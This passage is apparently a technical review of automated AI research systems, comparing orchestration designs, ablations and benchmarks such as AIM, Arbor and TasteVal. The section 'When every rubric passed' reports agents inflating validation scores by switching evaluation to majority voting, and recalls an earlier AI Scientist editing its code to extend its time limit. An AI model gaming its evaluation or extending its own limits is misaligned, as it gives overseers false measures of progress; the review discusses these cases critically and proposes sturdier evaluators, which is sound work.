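| | Starting program | Best result after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 52.7% | 71.9% |
| Test accuracy | 47.8% | 68.0% |

The gain is about 20 points on both sets, far more than could come from luck in choosing the best of 50 validation scores. However, the best program from the two-worker runs sometimes failed when the researchers retrained it. Its aggressive settings could make training unstable, and a search that trains each program only once can't detect that.

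The improvements came mostly from known techniques. One drops problems on which the model's attempts are all right or all wrong, since these have no effect on the weights. Another lets training raise the probability of promising but unlikely words by more. The agents could have found these techniques on the web, and the backbone's training data probably included them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the search selected and combined existing methods. The result is useful engineering, but it only weakly supports their hope that the system will go beyond hill-climbing, in which an agent makes one small improvement after another.

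Another case study, on Doc-to-LoRA, comes closer to a new idea. In this method, a network reads a document and produces small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. Long documents are split into chunks, and the changes from different chunks interfere when combined. In the Claude run, redesigning the network or adding training objectives left accuracy at or below 51.7% on a test that asked for one of several numbers hidden in a text. Making the combination depend on the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98.0%. The human brief had already listed ways of merging the changes as the first direction to explore, including weighting and gating, so the agents' own contribution was to make the weighting depend on the question.

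### More workers, and workers without shared memory

Lange and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning search with one, two and four workers, three times each. Two workers matched the single worker's best score in less than half the time. Four workers did not reliably improve on two.

With twice the hardware, two workers can run twice as many experiments per hour, so they should take roughly half the time if the experiments stay equally useful. The halved time therefore suggests that two workers lose little by running experiments side by side. It is less clear that they search better than one worker running the same number of experiments.

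Lange and colleagues suggest that larger groups of workers crowd around similar small improvements. Another possible explanation is that each line of work gets shorter as the group grows, because workers don't pass programs to one another. If the workers divide the 50 cycles evenly, one worker can build up to 50 changes on top of each other, two workers 25 each, and four workers only 12 or 13. AIRA_2 has no such limit, and its eight workers did better than one even at equal compute. The two systems ran on different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

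In the second ablation, two workers searched without seeing each other's memory or conclusions. Progress was slower than with shared memory, and the gap between the better and worse worker was wider. The final best scores were slightly lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

With three runs on each side, that test could have missed a real difference. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run with shared memory had beaten every run without it, a two-sided rank test would give *p* = 0.1. The finding about speed makes sense because a worker that reads about a failed idea can skip it. Shared memory should matter most when experiments are expensive or the deadline is close, because each worker can find the same improvements alone if given enough time.

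### Seventy campaigns with different models and harnesses

The broader comparison covered five research tasks, including world models (which predict the next frames of a video game) and methods for tuning hyperparameters. Lange and colleagues combined four harnesses with various models to make 14 configurations. Each configuration ran 20 cycles on each task and wrote a paper, for 70 campaigns.

An automated reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini rated each paper from 1 to 10. Papers from newer models generally received higher ratings. Changing the harness but not the model made little difference, and no harness was best with every model. OpenCode ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model companies' own harnesses had no consistent advantage.

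These ratings measure research quality only roughly. Across the 70 campaigns, they correlated at 0.44 with the programs' actual performance when Lange and colleagues ranked both within each task. In the top-rated paper on learned optimizers (optimizers that are themselves neural networks), the new method performed near chance on its final test data. In the top-rated paper on tabular data, balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, rose from 0.606 to 0.778, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766.

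Lange and colleagues also compared three configurations on the fine-tuning task, where they could measure accuracy directly. Kimi K3, running in a harness called Pi, reached scores similar to those of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, but it did so faster and more consistently, and its model calls cost 75% less. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex improved less because it never adjusted the hyperparameters after changing the algorithm. It had taken literally the brief's instruction to try one variant with one set of hyperparameters and no tuning. Both the model and the harness differed between configurations, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

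### When every rubric passed

In two of the three Kimi runs, agents raised their validation scores by changing how the program measured accuracy. The original program took one answer to each problem, while the altered versions let the model answer several times and used the most common answer. If a model solves a problem in 60% of independent attempts, a majority of five attempts will be correct about 68% of the time, so the score rises by eight points without any improvement in the model.

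Majority voting is a legitimate technique, but the task was to improve training. The brief did not require the evaluation procedure to stay the same. Its rubrics required higher accuracy, training without crashes, a program that still ran with the evaluator, and a record of the results. The altered programs met all of these, and the evaluator did not flag them. The researchers found the changes only by checking the programs by hand. They found more cases in the runs without shared memory, and excluded all of them from the comparisons. Kimi still reached high scores faster than the other two.

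The first AI Scientist showed a similar weakness when it edited its own code to extend its time limit. A rubric against changing the evaluation would catch the majority vote, but only because we now know to look for it. A sturdier fix is to keep the measurement outside the agent's control. For example, the evaluator could load the trained model and ask it each question once. Lange and colleagues took a similar approach in their task on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. Their evaluator imports the trained network and runs it on the held-out data, so the agent's code never touches that data.

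The Error Diffusion project also depended on human checking. The researchers removed citations that didn't support the text and corrected a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" another, saying instead that the two were on par. The artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 then accepted the paper.

### Does the orchestration matter?

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomous research depends on how agents are orchestrated as well as on the model. Their ablations support only the narrower claim that, on one task, a second worker and a shared memory made the search faster but didn't clearly improve its final result. Their comparison of harnesses can't support the broader claim, because every harness ran inside the same scaffold.

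The paper and its appendices report no experiment that removes the contract, switches off the rubrics or gives both jobs to one agent. The appendices describe an agent for ablation studies, but it removes parts of the programs the system discovered, not parts of the system itself.

A useful test would compare three versions with the same model and number of cycles. In the first, a single agent would read the history, choose an idea and code it. In the second, the same agent would have to write the full contract before coding. The third would be the current design. The difference between the first two would measure the value of writing the contract, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of a separate executor. The contract may matter more than the separate executor, because a single agent can also write down a hypothesis and a list of checks before coding.

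The split could be worthwhile on a task like this one even if better planning avoided only a few wasted training runs. The ideation agent's extra computation is mainly for reading and writing text, while each experiment occupies two H100 processors for one to two hours.

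## Managing a pool of ideas: the Agentic Idea Manager

The Agentic Idea Manager (AIM), a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, keeps a pool of dozens of ideas but has time to test only some of them, so most of its design concerns how to choose which ones to test. The Agentic Scientist doesn't face this choice because it tests each idea as soon as it has written the contract.

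*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes solution-driven search from idea-driven search. Solution-driven search keeps a set of programs and changes them directly, as AIDE and AIRA do. Idea-driven search keeps a set of ideas described in words, picks one and gives it to a separate agent to code. In the leaf example, "train on full-size photographs" is one idea, and ten scripts that do this with different learning rates are ten programs. A solution-driven search could run all ten without recording that they test the same idea. An idea-driven search counts them as one idea, but it may drop that idea after a single badly written script.

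In their formulation, *x* is an idea, *g*(*x*) is the program that the coding agent makes from it, and *v* is the evaluator. The idea's score is then

*f*(*x*) = *v*(*g*(*x*)).

If testing idea *x* uses *c*(*x*) of a total budget *N*, the system should choose ideas *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to make the highest *f*(*x*ᵢ) as large as possible, while keeping *c*(*x*₁) + … + *c*(*x*ₙ) ≤ *N*. The formula treats *g* as fixed, so an idea always leads to the same program. In practice, a coding agent may implement an idea well on one attempt and badly on the next, so a low score can result from either the idea or the code.

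### Lists, trees and beams

Earlier idea-driven systems organise their ideas by fixed rules. DeepScientist keeps a list and picks from it with a formula that balances promise against uncertainty. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from the same Google group as AIM, uses a beam, keeping the few best branches each round and filling the other places with new ideas derived from them.

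Arbor, described in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), organizes its hypotheses in a tree, with broad directions near the root and specific experiments at the leaves. A long-running coordinator manages the tree and sends each leaf to a short-lived executor, which may repair its code but may not change the hypothesis. After each result, the coordinator records the lesson in the leaf and updates every node above it. On MLE-bench Lite, Arbor won medals in 18 of 22 competitions (81.8%). It won 14 (63.6%) with a flat list instead of the tree, and 12 (54.5%) with the tree but no lessons passed upward. Passing lessons upward therefore seems to matter at least as much as the tree.

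A system that searches over programs may also choose among ideas, as *AdaEvolve* (2026) does when its search stalls. It keeps programs in separate populations called islands, gives more of its budget to islands that have recently improved, and explores more widely on those that have stalled. When every island stalls, a separate model call analyzes the recent failures and proposes a new tactic, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming. The scaffold then adds that tactic to the prompts that produce new programs.

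### One round of AIM

AIM starts with about ten ideas, which a model generates from the task description and a short research brief. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Organise.** A model call sorts the whole pool into two to five clusters of ideas that work in a similar way. It sorts the pool afresh each round, so an idea can move to another cluster as results come in.
2. **Estimate.** Another call ranks the clusters by promise, using each cluster's theme, the number of ideas tested and their scores. Further calls rank the untested ideas inside each cluster from their titles, hypotheses and abstracts.
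3. **Dispatch.** For each parallel branch, the system decides whether to exploit a promising cluster or explore a neglected one. It makes the same choice again for the idea within that cluster, and a second call then picks the specific idea.
4. **Solve.** A coding agent, the solver, implements the idea and improves its program over several experiments. On the faster tasks, AIM divides 300 experiments among 25 branches, so each solver gets 12.
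5. **Audit.** An auditor checks whether the program is legitimate and whether it tests the idea that the solver received.
6. **Expand.** The system extracts lessons from the results and adds new ideas to the pool.
7. **Plan.** The Resource Planner decides how many branches to run in the next round.

This is a planner–executor design that splits the planning across several model calls. The solver still makes many decisions itself, because it can revise its program up to 12 times before the idea manager gets a result.

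New ideas come from four sources:

| Source | What it produces | Share of new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | A better version of an idea that scored well | 24–31% |
| Combination | An idea that borrows from another branch's result or a recorded lesson | 35–41% |
| New direction | An idea with no parent in the pool | 29–32% |
| Repair | A fix for an idea whose program failed | The small remainder |

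Each branch can add at most three ideas per round, with no more than one from each source. The scaffold discards any combination that doesn't name the result or lesson it borrows from.

The Resource Planner decides how many branches AIM runs in each round. Running 25 branches in groups of five gives AIM five rounds, and so four chances to use what it has learned. The first round always has five branches, but if later rounds have three or four, the same budget allows seven rounds. The planner usually chose fewer than five branches, so AIM got feedback more often but tested fewer ideas in parallel.

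### When the code tests a different idea

AIM's auditor, a language model, reads the task, the idea, the code and the scores. If it flags a program as trivial, as a solution to the wrong task, or as reward hacking, AIM discards the result, but the experiments still count against the budget. If the only fault is that the code doesn't match the idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe the code and credits the score to the new version.

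In one case the task was to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on an ordinary processor. The idea was to use the standard exponential function, on the theory that a custom approximation would compete with other calculations for the same hardware. The solver wrote a custom approximation anyway. Without an audit, AIM would have recorded the score as evidence that the standard function was better, even though the program never used it. The next round might then have produced several refinements of an untested idea.

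The Agentic Scientist would instead leave the contract incomplete and the hypothesis untested. AIM gets more information from the experiment because it keeps the result as evidence for whatever the code did. In AIM's pseudocode, the original idea stays in the pool without a score and may or may not be tried again.

Choi and colleagues found far fewer mismatches after the auditor rewrote the ideas. This is weak evidence that the rewriting is accurate, because a language model judged the match both times, and a description written from the code should fit the code. They didn't report how often human readers agreed with the auditor.

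Mismatches are common in other systems. Meng and colleagues used repeated language-model judgments to compare the stated method with the code in 75 papers written by five automated research systems. The two matched in 14 of 15 papers by ScientistOne, which checks its claims against its records while it writes. The match rate ranged from 20% to 80% across the other four systems. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch, so these figures exclude simplifications and other smaller departures from the plan.

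### The analogy with Bayesian optimisation

AIM borrows its structure from Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing expensive experiments. The method fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. For each untested option *x*, the surrogate gives a predicted score *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*). An acquisition function then uses both to pick the next experiment. One common rule picks the option with the highest

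*μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*),

where *κ* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose a small network has a predicted accuracy of 0.88 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and a large one 0.86 with an uncertainty of 0.05. With *κ* = 1 the totals are 0.89 and 0.91, so the method tries the large network.

AIM's clusters and ranks take the place of the surrogate, and its explore-or-exploit decisions take the place of the acquisition function. Unlike a surrogate, though, a ranking doesn't show how much better one idea is than the next, or how certain the estimate is. No rule of probability determines how the ranks change when a new result arrives, so two calls with the same evidence could produce different orders.

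AIM also explores differently from Bayesian optimisation. When exploring within a cluster, it prompts the model to pick a poorly ranked idea, preferably one that works in a way not yet tried. But an idea can rank poorly because the model has good reason to think it will fail. Bayesian optimisation would pass over such an idea because its predicted score and uncertainty are both low.

The ranks contain some information. On five tasks, Choi and colleagues compared the predicted order of the clusters with the order of their later scores and found an average correlation of about 0.71. This measure is coarse because each round has at most five clusters. With three clusters and no ties, for example, the correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

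DeepScientist is closer to the original method, and *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes it as treating discovery as a Bayesian optimisation problem. Some evidence suggests that explicit predictions help a language model search. In *BayesEvolve* (2026), a model that kept explicit predictions reached an average error of 0.195 on five numerical test functions after 100 evaluations, while a model with only a memory of past experiments reached 0.425. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a language model reached 0.229, which is about level with 0.195 given the margins of error.

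Those functions take numbers as input, so the distance between two options is easy to measure, but research ideas have no such natural distance. Two ideas can share most of their vocabulary and still work in quite different ways. When Choi and colleagues grouped ideas by the similarity of their text embeddings, AIM did worse than when the language model did the clustering.

### Thirty-three ideas for choosing training data

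One of AIM's test tasks is to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, which come from 19 sources. The evaluation code fine-tunes a small language model on the chosen examples and measures how well it follows instructions. By the third round of one run, AIM had 33 ideas and had tested eight:

| Rank | Cluster | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the examples by source and other labels | 7 | 1 | 0.377 |
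| 2 | Use fixed rules and measures of varied vocabulary | 9 | 3 | 0.285 |
| 3 | Use the base model to judge difficulty and set the order | 8 | 2 | 0.193 |
| 4 | Have a language model probe or judge the examples | 9 | 2 | 0.137 |

The order follows the best scores exactly. In its recorded reasons, AIM also cites lessons from earlier failures, which counted against the methods in the last cluster.

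AIM sent two branches to the top cluster. The first exploited the best-ranked idea there, a refinement of the current leader that also balanced the examples by length to remove very short answers. The second explored an idea ranked fifth of six, which grouped the examples by their wording and ignored the source labels. The first scored 0.119, and the second scored 0.377, tying the best result so far. A third branch scored 0.230.

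Choi and colleagues use this outcome to show why AIM needs both kinds of choice. But the ranking within a cluster was also badly wrong in this case, and their correlation of 0.71 applies only to the ranking of whole clusters. If such errors are frequent, picking a few ideas at random would give much of the same protection, but one round is too little evidence to tell how frequent they are.

### Results on ten AutoLab tasks

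The tests used ten tasks from a benchmark for long optimisation problems, introduced in *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each task starts from a correct but weak program. In five, the agent has to speed up code that runs on a CPU, and in three, code that runs on a GPU. Only two, the data-selection task and one on predicting video frames, involve training a model.

For the speed tasks, a program with running time *t* scores

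*s* = ½ · log(*t*_B / *t*) / log(*t*_B / *t*_R),

where *t*_B is the time of the starting program and *t*_R that of a human-written reference. Matching the reference gives 0.5, and the score can't go above 1. The two model-training tasks use a linear scale on which the reference scores 1. Choi and colleagues multiply all scores by 100.

Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same limits on experiments and hours, with three runs per task. The five CPU tasks allowed 300 experiments and six hours, while the longer tasks allowed 60 experiments and either 12 or 24 hours. AdaEvolve and AIRA couldn't handle the video task, which requires several output files, so the table also gives averages over the four long tasks that every system in that group completed. EvoX is another evolutionary search over programs.

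| System | Searches over | Five shorter tasks | Five long tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Ideas | 67.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| ScientistOne | Ideas | 65.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| AdaEvolve | Programs | 63.3 | – | 44.8 |
| AIRA, evolutionary | Programs | 62.6 | – | – |
| DeepScientist | Ideas | 61.9 | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| AIRA, tree search | Programs | 61.7 | – | 42.2 |
| Arbor, depth 3 | Ideas | 60.6 | 41.3 | 43.2 |
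| AI Scientist-v2 | Ideas | 56.8 | – | – |
| EvoX | Programs | 54.7 | – | – |

AIM has the best average in every column, but the other idea-driven systems do not generally beat systems that search over programs. On the shorter tasks, AdaEvolve and the evolutionary version of AIRA beat DeepScientist, Arbor and AI Scientist-v2. AdaEvolve also beat Arbor and DeepScientist on the four long tasks. Whether a system searches over ideas or programs seems to matter less than how well it manages them.

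AIM's average lead over ScientistOne on the shorter tasks is small, at 1.6 points, and more than half of it comes from the attention task, where AIM scored 90.5 and ScientistOne 86.2. Based on AutoLab's published times, those scores correspond to about 20 and 23 milliseconds, down from 750 at the start. It is unclear how reliable the average lead is, because the paper labels the same margins of error as standard errors in one table and standard deviations in another. The lead is about 1.7 standard errors if the first label is correct and about three if the second is.

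On the long tasks, two-thirds of AIM's lead over ScientistOne comes from data selection, where AIM scored 61.8 and ScientistOne 45.1. AdaEvolve beat both with 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that this task rewards many small adjustments to one recipe, which suits a search that keeps changing its best program. That can't be the whole explanation, because AIRA's tree search also changes programs directly and scored only 38.4. The task's scale also makes the differences look larger than they are, since the 21 points between AdaEvolve and AIM represent about two percentage points of accuracy.

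### Equal limits, unequal use

The systems had the same limits but didn't use them equally. On four of the long tasks, with a limit of 60 experiments, AIRA's tree search made almost exactly 120 model calls, or two per experiment. On the attention task, with a limit of 300 experiments, it made 121, which suggests it ran only about 60 experiments before its six hours ran out. AIM's higher score there may come partly from running more experiments rather than from choosing better ones.

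AIM also reads more text. On the attention task it read 90 million tokens per run, compared with 70 million for ScientistOne, 14 million for Arbor and 0.9 million for AIRA's tree search. It wrote less than AIRA, so the difference in cost is smaller than those figures suggest. Whether the extra reading improves the score depends on the task. On a task to speed up a Fourier transform, AIM read about a hundred times as much as AIRA's tree search and scored 56.5, compared with 56.4 for the tree search.

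AIM looks more efficient than ScientistOne, which uses a similar number of tokens. It reached ScientistOne's best score with fewer tokens on nine of the ten tasks, and up to 3.1 times faster on the attention task. AIM generally needed more experiments than the other systems to reach its own best score, probably because it explores many different directions in the early rounds.

### Which parts helped

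Choi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AIM on the attention task:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.5 |
| Predicted scores in place of ranks | 89.3 |
| No explicit choice to explore or exploit | 89.2 |
| No clustering | 89.0 |
| Five branches in every round | 88.1 |
| No ranking | 87.9 |
| No auditor | 87.6 |
| No clustering or ranking | 85.9 |
| Clustering by text embeddings | 83.4 |

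Organising the pool appears to help most. Without clusters or ranks, AIM falls to about the level of ScientistOne. The auditor also seems to help, since the version without it scored lower even though it could count programs that the auditor would have rejected. But these are small differences on one task, and the margins of error for the last two versions in the table are close to three points, so the gaps of just over one point could easily be noise.

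In an appendix experiment, Claude Code replaced the solver in both AIM and ScientistOne. AIM averaged 65.5 on the five shorter tasks and ScientistOne averaged 64.5. AIM was ahead on four tasks and tied on the fifth, so its small advantage doesn't depend on one solver. Neither experiment included a single agent that did the whole job.

### Why breadth might help

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for searching over ideas. Suppose a task has *K* distinct research directions, and *G* of them can lead to a result close to the best. A search that tries *C* different directions at random finds at least one of the good ones with probability

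*P* = 1 − (*K* − *G*)/*K* × (*K* − *G* − 1)/(*K* − 1) × …,

with one fraction for each direction tried. If 2 of 30 directions are good, five picks find one with probability 0.31 and ten picks with probability 0.56. If 10 of the 30 are good, five picks are enough for a probability of 0.89. Breadth is therefore most valuable when good directions are rare.

They also give a simpler condition. To succeed with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to try

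*C* ≥ (*K*/*G*) ln(1/*δ*)

directions, provided that there are that many. This is a cautious bound. For a 90% chance in the example with two good directions, it asks for 35 directions, more than exist, while the exact formula gives 21.

An idea search can guarantee breadth by assigning each experiment to a different idea. A program search might try just as many directions, but only if its code changes happen to lead there. Breadth is therefore easier to control in an idea search, though not always greater.

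The argument assumes that every program belongs to exactly one direction and that the solver implements each idea faithfully. The second assumption is why AIM needs an auditor. The argument also assumes that every untried direction is equally likely to be good. If that were true, ranking untested ideas would be pointless, so the argument does not account for AIM's ranking, which is supposed to pick out the better ideas.

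The most doubtful assumption is that trying a good direction is enough to discover that it is good. Suppose a system can run 20 experiments, and two of 30 possible directions are good. Running four experiments on each of five directions will find a good one with probability 0.31, if four are always enough to recognise it. Running two on each of ten directions would raise this to 0.56 if two were always enough. But if two experiments reveal a good direction only half the time, the probability drops back to 0.31, and trying more directions gains nothing. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and AIM compromises by giving each idea several experiments.

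To check the argument against real runs, they used embeddings of the code to measure how much the programs in each search differed. On the attention task, the average distance between programs was 0.115 for AIM and 0.120 for ScientistOne, compared with 0.030 for AdaEvolve. Yet AdaEvolve scored 85.3, almost as high as ScientistOne's 86.2. On a sorting task, Arbor had the most varied programs of the six systems measured, but one of the lowest scores. Idea-driven systems often search more widely, but the link between variety and a better final score is weak.

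### The missing single agent

The main comparison contains no plain single-agent loop, so it can't show whether AIM's separate idea manager helped. Xu and colleagues ran such a loop on the same tasks with the same model. Its scores averaged 49 on the five shorter tasks and 34 on the five long ones, compared with AIM's 67.0 and 55.8. On the long tasks, it was about level with DeepScientist. But on a task to speed up encryption, the loop scored 69, above AIM's 66.4.

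These figures come from different hardware and budgets. The attention task, for example, allowed two hours instead of six. The loop also tended to stop early with Gemini, which took a median of 12 steps across the whole benchmark, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude, the same loop scored higher than AIM with Gemini on six of the ten tasks.

Prompting a single agent to keep working may improve results as much as a better search method. Xu and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.6 on 25 tasks in two simple scaffolds, one of which prompted the agent to keep optimising. The average score was 0.21 without that prompt and 0.64 with it. The scaffolds also differed in other ways, but the gap is far larger than any between AIM and its closest rivals.

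Arbor's own tests come closer to providing the missing comparison. Jin, Hu and colleagues ran Arbor and Claude Code on six tasks, giving both the same backbone, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same 48 hours. Arbor did better on all six, with token use on a similar scale. On questions that require long web searches, Arbor raised accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%, while Claude Code reached 53.3%.

Arbor had one advantage unrelated to its division of labour, which is that it could use the test data many times during a run. It adopts a new program only after checking that the program improves the test score, whereas Claude Code apparently had to choose by its development score alone. This could explain a small gap like the one on 53 terminal tasks, where Arbor passed 77.4% and Claude Code 71.7%, a difference of three tasks. It is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap on 300 web-search questions. The differences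 were much smaller on the two language-model training tasks. On one, Arbor reached the target loss in 3,237.5 steps and Claude Code in 3,287.5. On the other, Karpathy's autoresearch, their final losses were 1.028 and 1.033.

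## TasteVal: a planner that never touches the code

Arbor's lead over Claude Code could come from better ideas, better code or its extra access to the test data. One way to isolate the ideas is to give every planner the same executor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure "experimental research taste", the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. It doesn't include choosing which problem to work on.

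In TasteVal, the model under test is the planner, called the Researcher. The executor, called the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code. Human experts direct the same Coder, which is not told whether a request comes from a person or a model.

### One experiment, from request to report

1. The Researcher describes one experiment in words.
2. A language model called the experiment monitor reads the description. It rejects any request that contains code or low-level optimisations, dictates where files should go, leaves research decisions to the Coder or would reveal test data. A rejected request uses no processor time.
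3. The Coder writes the code and runs it. If an important detail is missing, or the experiment can't run as described, the Coder must mark it as failed and explain why.
4. The Coder scores the result on the validation and test data. It writes a report of what happened, without conclusions or suggestions.
5. A report monitor checks the report for test scores and research advice before the Researcher reads it.

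During a run, the Researcher can watch the training curves and cancel the experiment. It can also ask the Liaison, a model that reads the Coder's transcript, about the Coder's progress. The Researcher never sees the code or the test score.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's sample task, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of web text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages to train a small language model. The first request is for an equal share of each language, with documents in their original order. Zulu and Basque have too little text to fill their shares, so the request is to repeat their documents. It also includes the random seed for shuffling, the training settings and the figures to report.

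Under these rules, the executor that shrank the leaf photographs without reporting it would have had to mark the experiment as failed. The drawback is that every request has to be complete, which takes practice. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 requests per expert run, three-quarters of them because details were missing. The share it rejected fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of processor time. Opus 5.5 averaged only about one rejection every two runs.

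### Tasks, experts and the compute multiplier

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data. Each run has one H100 GPU and ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The time spent generating the Researcher's tokens doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so only the 120-hour limit restricts how long it can think.

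The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If *s* is the lower of the two final scores, then

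*M* = (hours the expert needed to reach *s*) / (hours the model needed to reach *s*).

The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes with a score after 40 hours and the model first reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1.

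A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half as many processors would be enough, because a longer run gives the planner more chances to learn from results, while extra processors only add more experiments to each round.

The measure also has a ceiling, because once a model passes the expert's best score, the multiplier reflects only how quickly it got there. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units using models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. The figures for the newest models are thus indirect estimates, and the conversion ratio behind them varies up to ninefold between tasks.

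### Twenty planners with one coder

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
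| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts by a statistically significant margin. It cost $282 per run, including the processor, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favors the experts, because the model's result is an average of six runs, while the human result is the best of about three people on each task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25, almost the same as on all eight.

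Its final score was only 14% above the experts', a much smaller lead than 2.3 suggests. Improvements probably come slowly late in a run, so a small gain in score can take many hours. That is probably also why the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final score only about every 14.6 months.

With the same coder throughout, the multiplier rose about 85-fold when the planner changed from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. A strong executor can't make up for a weak planner on these tasks. On Jiang, Cheng and colleagues' questions about financial documents, by contrast, a larger planner lowered the score. A bad plan does more harm in TasteVal because it can use up hours of a 40-hour budget.

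This shows that planning can be measured separately from coding, but the two skills may still develop together. Among the leading models, the multiplier closely follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. A builder who needs a good planner could therefore choose the strongest general model, which would probably also be a good coder.

More reasoning between experiments may help too. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that required the model to write 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment. The model often wrote numerical predictions and stopping conditions before an experiment. On six tasks, the scaffold made it 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

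These results depend on the planner having a reliable score to work from. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and didn't tell the Researcher how they would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

### What the planners did differently

The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs. They then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for telling a real gain from luck. A planner can easily ask for repeats, so this is a planning weakness that a better executor wouldn't fix.

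Fable 5.1 also put several training runs into one request, while the experts usually tested a single change at a time. If a request covers four runs and the first goes badly, the planner has to cancel the whole request to stop the other three. Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6 experiments per run, usually because of bugs, while the experts cancelled 5.4. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these behaviors only for Fable 5.1, so Opus 5.5 may not share them.

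They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with different settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
- **Modified:** a combination with at least one part structurally changed.
- **Invented:** at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Submissions from weak runs were mostly tuned, and those from strong runs were mostly composed. The human experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the tasks may reward a good combination of known methods within 40 hours. A language model with web search did all the classifying.

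The research group Epoch AI has its own test, InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early InnovationEval evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is harder to score because there is no outcome to measure. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a related skill by having models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers are the preferences of experienced researchers, and other researchers agree with them only an estimated 77% of the time.

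### The same model with and without the split

Separating the Researcher from the code might hide some of its ability, because the Researcher can't look at a script to find out why an experiment failed. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job, writing and running its own code in Claude Code, with the same tasks and budgets and six runs per task. The studies of R&D-Agent, AgentX, the Agentic Scientist and AIM lack this matched comparison.

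| | Planner and executor | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Maximum for planning, high for coding | Maximum for everything |
| Can read the code and full logs | Only the executor | Yes |
| Compute multiplier | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 0.80 (0.38–1.80) |
| Model cost per run | $190 | $101 |
| Training runs | – | About three times as many |
| Times it scored its work | – | About half as many |

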